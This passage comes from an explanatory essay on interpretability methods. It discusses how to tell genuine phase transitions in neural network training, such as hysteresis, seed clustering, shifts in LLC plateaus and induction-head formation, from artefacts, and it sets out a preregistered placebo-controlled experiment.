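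*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) derives transitions of this kind for linear networks with more than two hidden layers. The loss has several local minima separated by barriers. Training noise rarely carries a network over a barrier, so the network tends to stay in its current minimum and shows hysteresis. Physicists call such changes first-order phase transitions. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that the term is partly a metaphor when applied to ordinary training, because training is far from thermodynamic equilibrium.

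Training can't run backwards, so a test for hysteresis has to vary something else. Carroll's regression models would suit this well. A researcher could start with a network that has memorised 16 rules and slowly add more, then start with a general network trained on 1,024 and slowly remove them. It would suggest hysteresis if the first network switched to the general solution at a much higher number of rules than the number at which the second began to memorise. Networks also need time to adapt, which would produce a similar gap, so the researcher should repeat the test more slowly to see whether the gap keeps shrinking, as it would if delay were the only cause.

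Chen and colleagues found something that resembles hysteresis. If they stopped suppressing syntactic attention early enough, it still jumped. If they suppressed it for longer, it did not jump before training ended, even though the networks had the same objective as ordinary ones once suppression stopped.

Clusters across seeds need similar care, because they can form even when no run changes abruptly. Suppose every run passes smoothly through a change that takes 200 steps, but its timing is spread evenly over 2,000 steps across seeds. At a checkpoint in the middle of that range, only about 10 per cent of the runs would be partway through the change. The rest would form two clusters, one of runs that haven't started the change and one of runs that have finished it. Lining up the runs by the time of the change, or comparing them after they have stopped changing, avoids this problem.

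The second experiment in Wang and Murfet's paper compares networks in this way. Their transformers learned to classify strings of brackets, and two algorithms gave perfect accuracy on the training data. One checked whether the brackets were properly nested, and the other checked only whether there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Different runs learned different algorithms. The researchers changed the share of runs that learned each algorithm by adjusting the data to raise the LLC of one. Plotting every run's score on strings that the two algorithms classify differently would show whether any networks ended up between the two.

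### When everything moves together

Many interventions also change the pace of training, which can move every boundary at once. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, halving the learning rate makes the network follow the same path at half the speed. A bend in the loss at step 1,000 moves to step 2,000, along with any LLC plateau or turn in the outputs at the same point. This would happen whether the boundary was a reorganisation or a gradual speed-up, so the detectors' continued agreement adds almost no evidence for either.

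If an intervention changes the loss function and analysts use the new loss in the changepoint search and the LLC estimator, both results can change even if the weights at every checkpoint stay the same. Analysts can avoid this by using the original loss and a fixed set of examples for all runs. The intervention's effect on training will still affect every detector that depends on the loss.

Comparing two boundaries helps separate a general change of pace from a specific effect. In Hoogland's language model, one boundary was at step 900 and another at step 8,500, after which the induction heads formed. If training became 1.5 times slower throughout, the boundaries would move to steps 1,350 and 12,750, and the ratio between them would stay at about 9.4. An intervention that affects only the induction heads should move the second boundary and leave the first near step 900.

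### A stronger test

A stronger experiment would combine a preregistered prediction, a placebo intervention and an outcome that doesn't depend on the loss. No published study seems to have done this for the three detectors. The experiment would be practical in small language models, and the induction circuit is a good target because researchers already know how to speed up or slow down its formation.

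The researchers would first train pilot models to measure how much the boundaries vary between seeds. Before training the main set, they would publish the exact change to the data, the detector settings, the range of steps where they expect the later boundary, and their prediction that the earlier boundary will not move. Testing several strengths of the intervention would make the prediction harder to satisfy by chance. If strength had no effect, four strengths would produce boundaries in the predicted order only 1 time in 24.

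The placebo would change the weight of tokens with no special connection to induction. It needs to change the early loss curve about as much as the real intervention does, and randomly chosen tokens may not do that, so researchers would use the pilot models to find a placebo that does. With five treated runs and five placebo runs, there are 252 ways to choose which five count as treated. If the treatment does no more than the placebo, all five treated boundaries would therefore come later than all five placebo boundaries only 1 time in 252.

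Researchers could use attention on repeated random tokens as the outcome, as Aoyama and colleagues did, while running the detectors on ordinary text. They should also convert the share of attention to log-odds, so that a steady change doesn't look like a jump. Whoever dates the change in attention shouldn't know which runs had the treatment or where the detectors put the boundary.

The possible results would then have different explanations:

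| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The later boundary and the change in attention move as predicted, but only in treated runs | The boundary depends on the induction circuit |
| Both boundaries move by the same factor, in treated and placebo runs | The intervention changed the pace of training |
| The later boundary moves, but the change in attention doesn't | The detectors are responding to something else that the intervention changed |
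| The change in attention moves, but the later boundary doesn't | The boundary marks a different event |

These results should be reported separately for each detector, because an average over detectors would hide a case where the LLC plateau moved with the change in attention but the bend in the loss did not.
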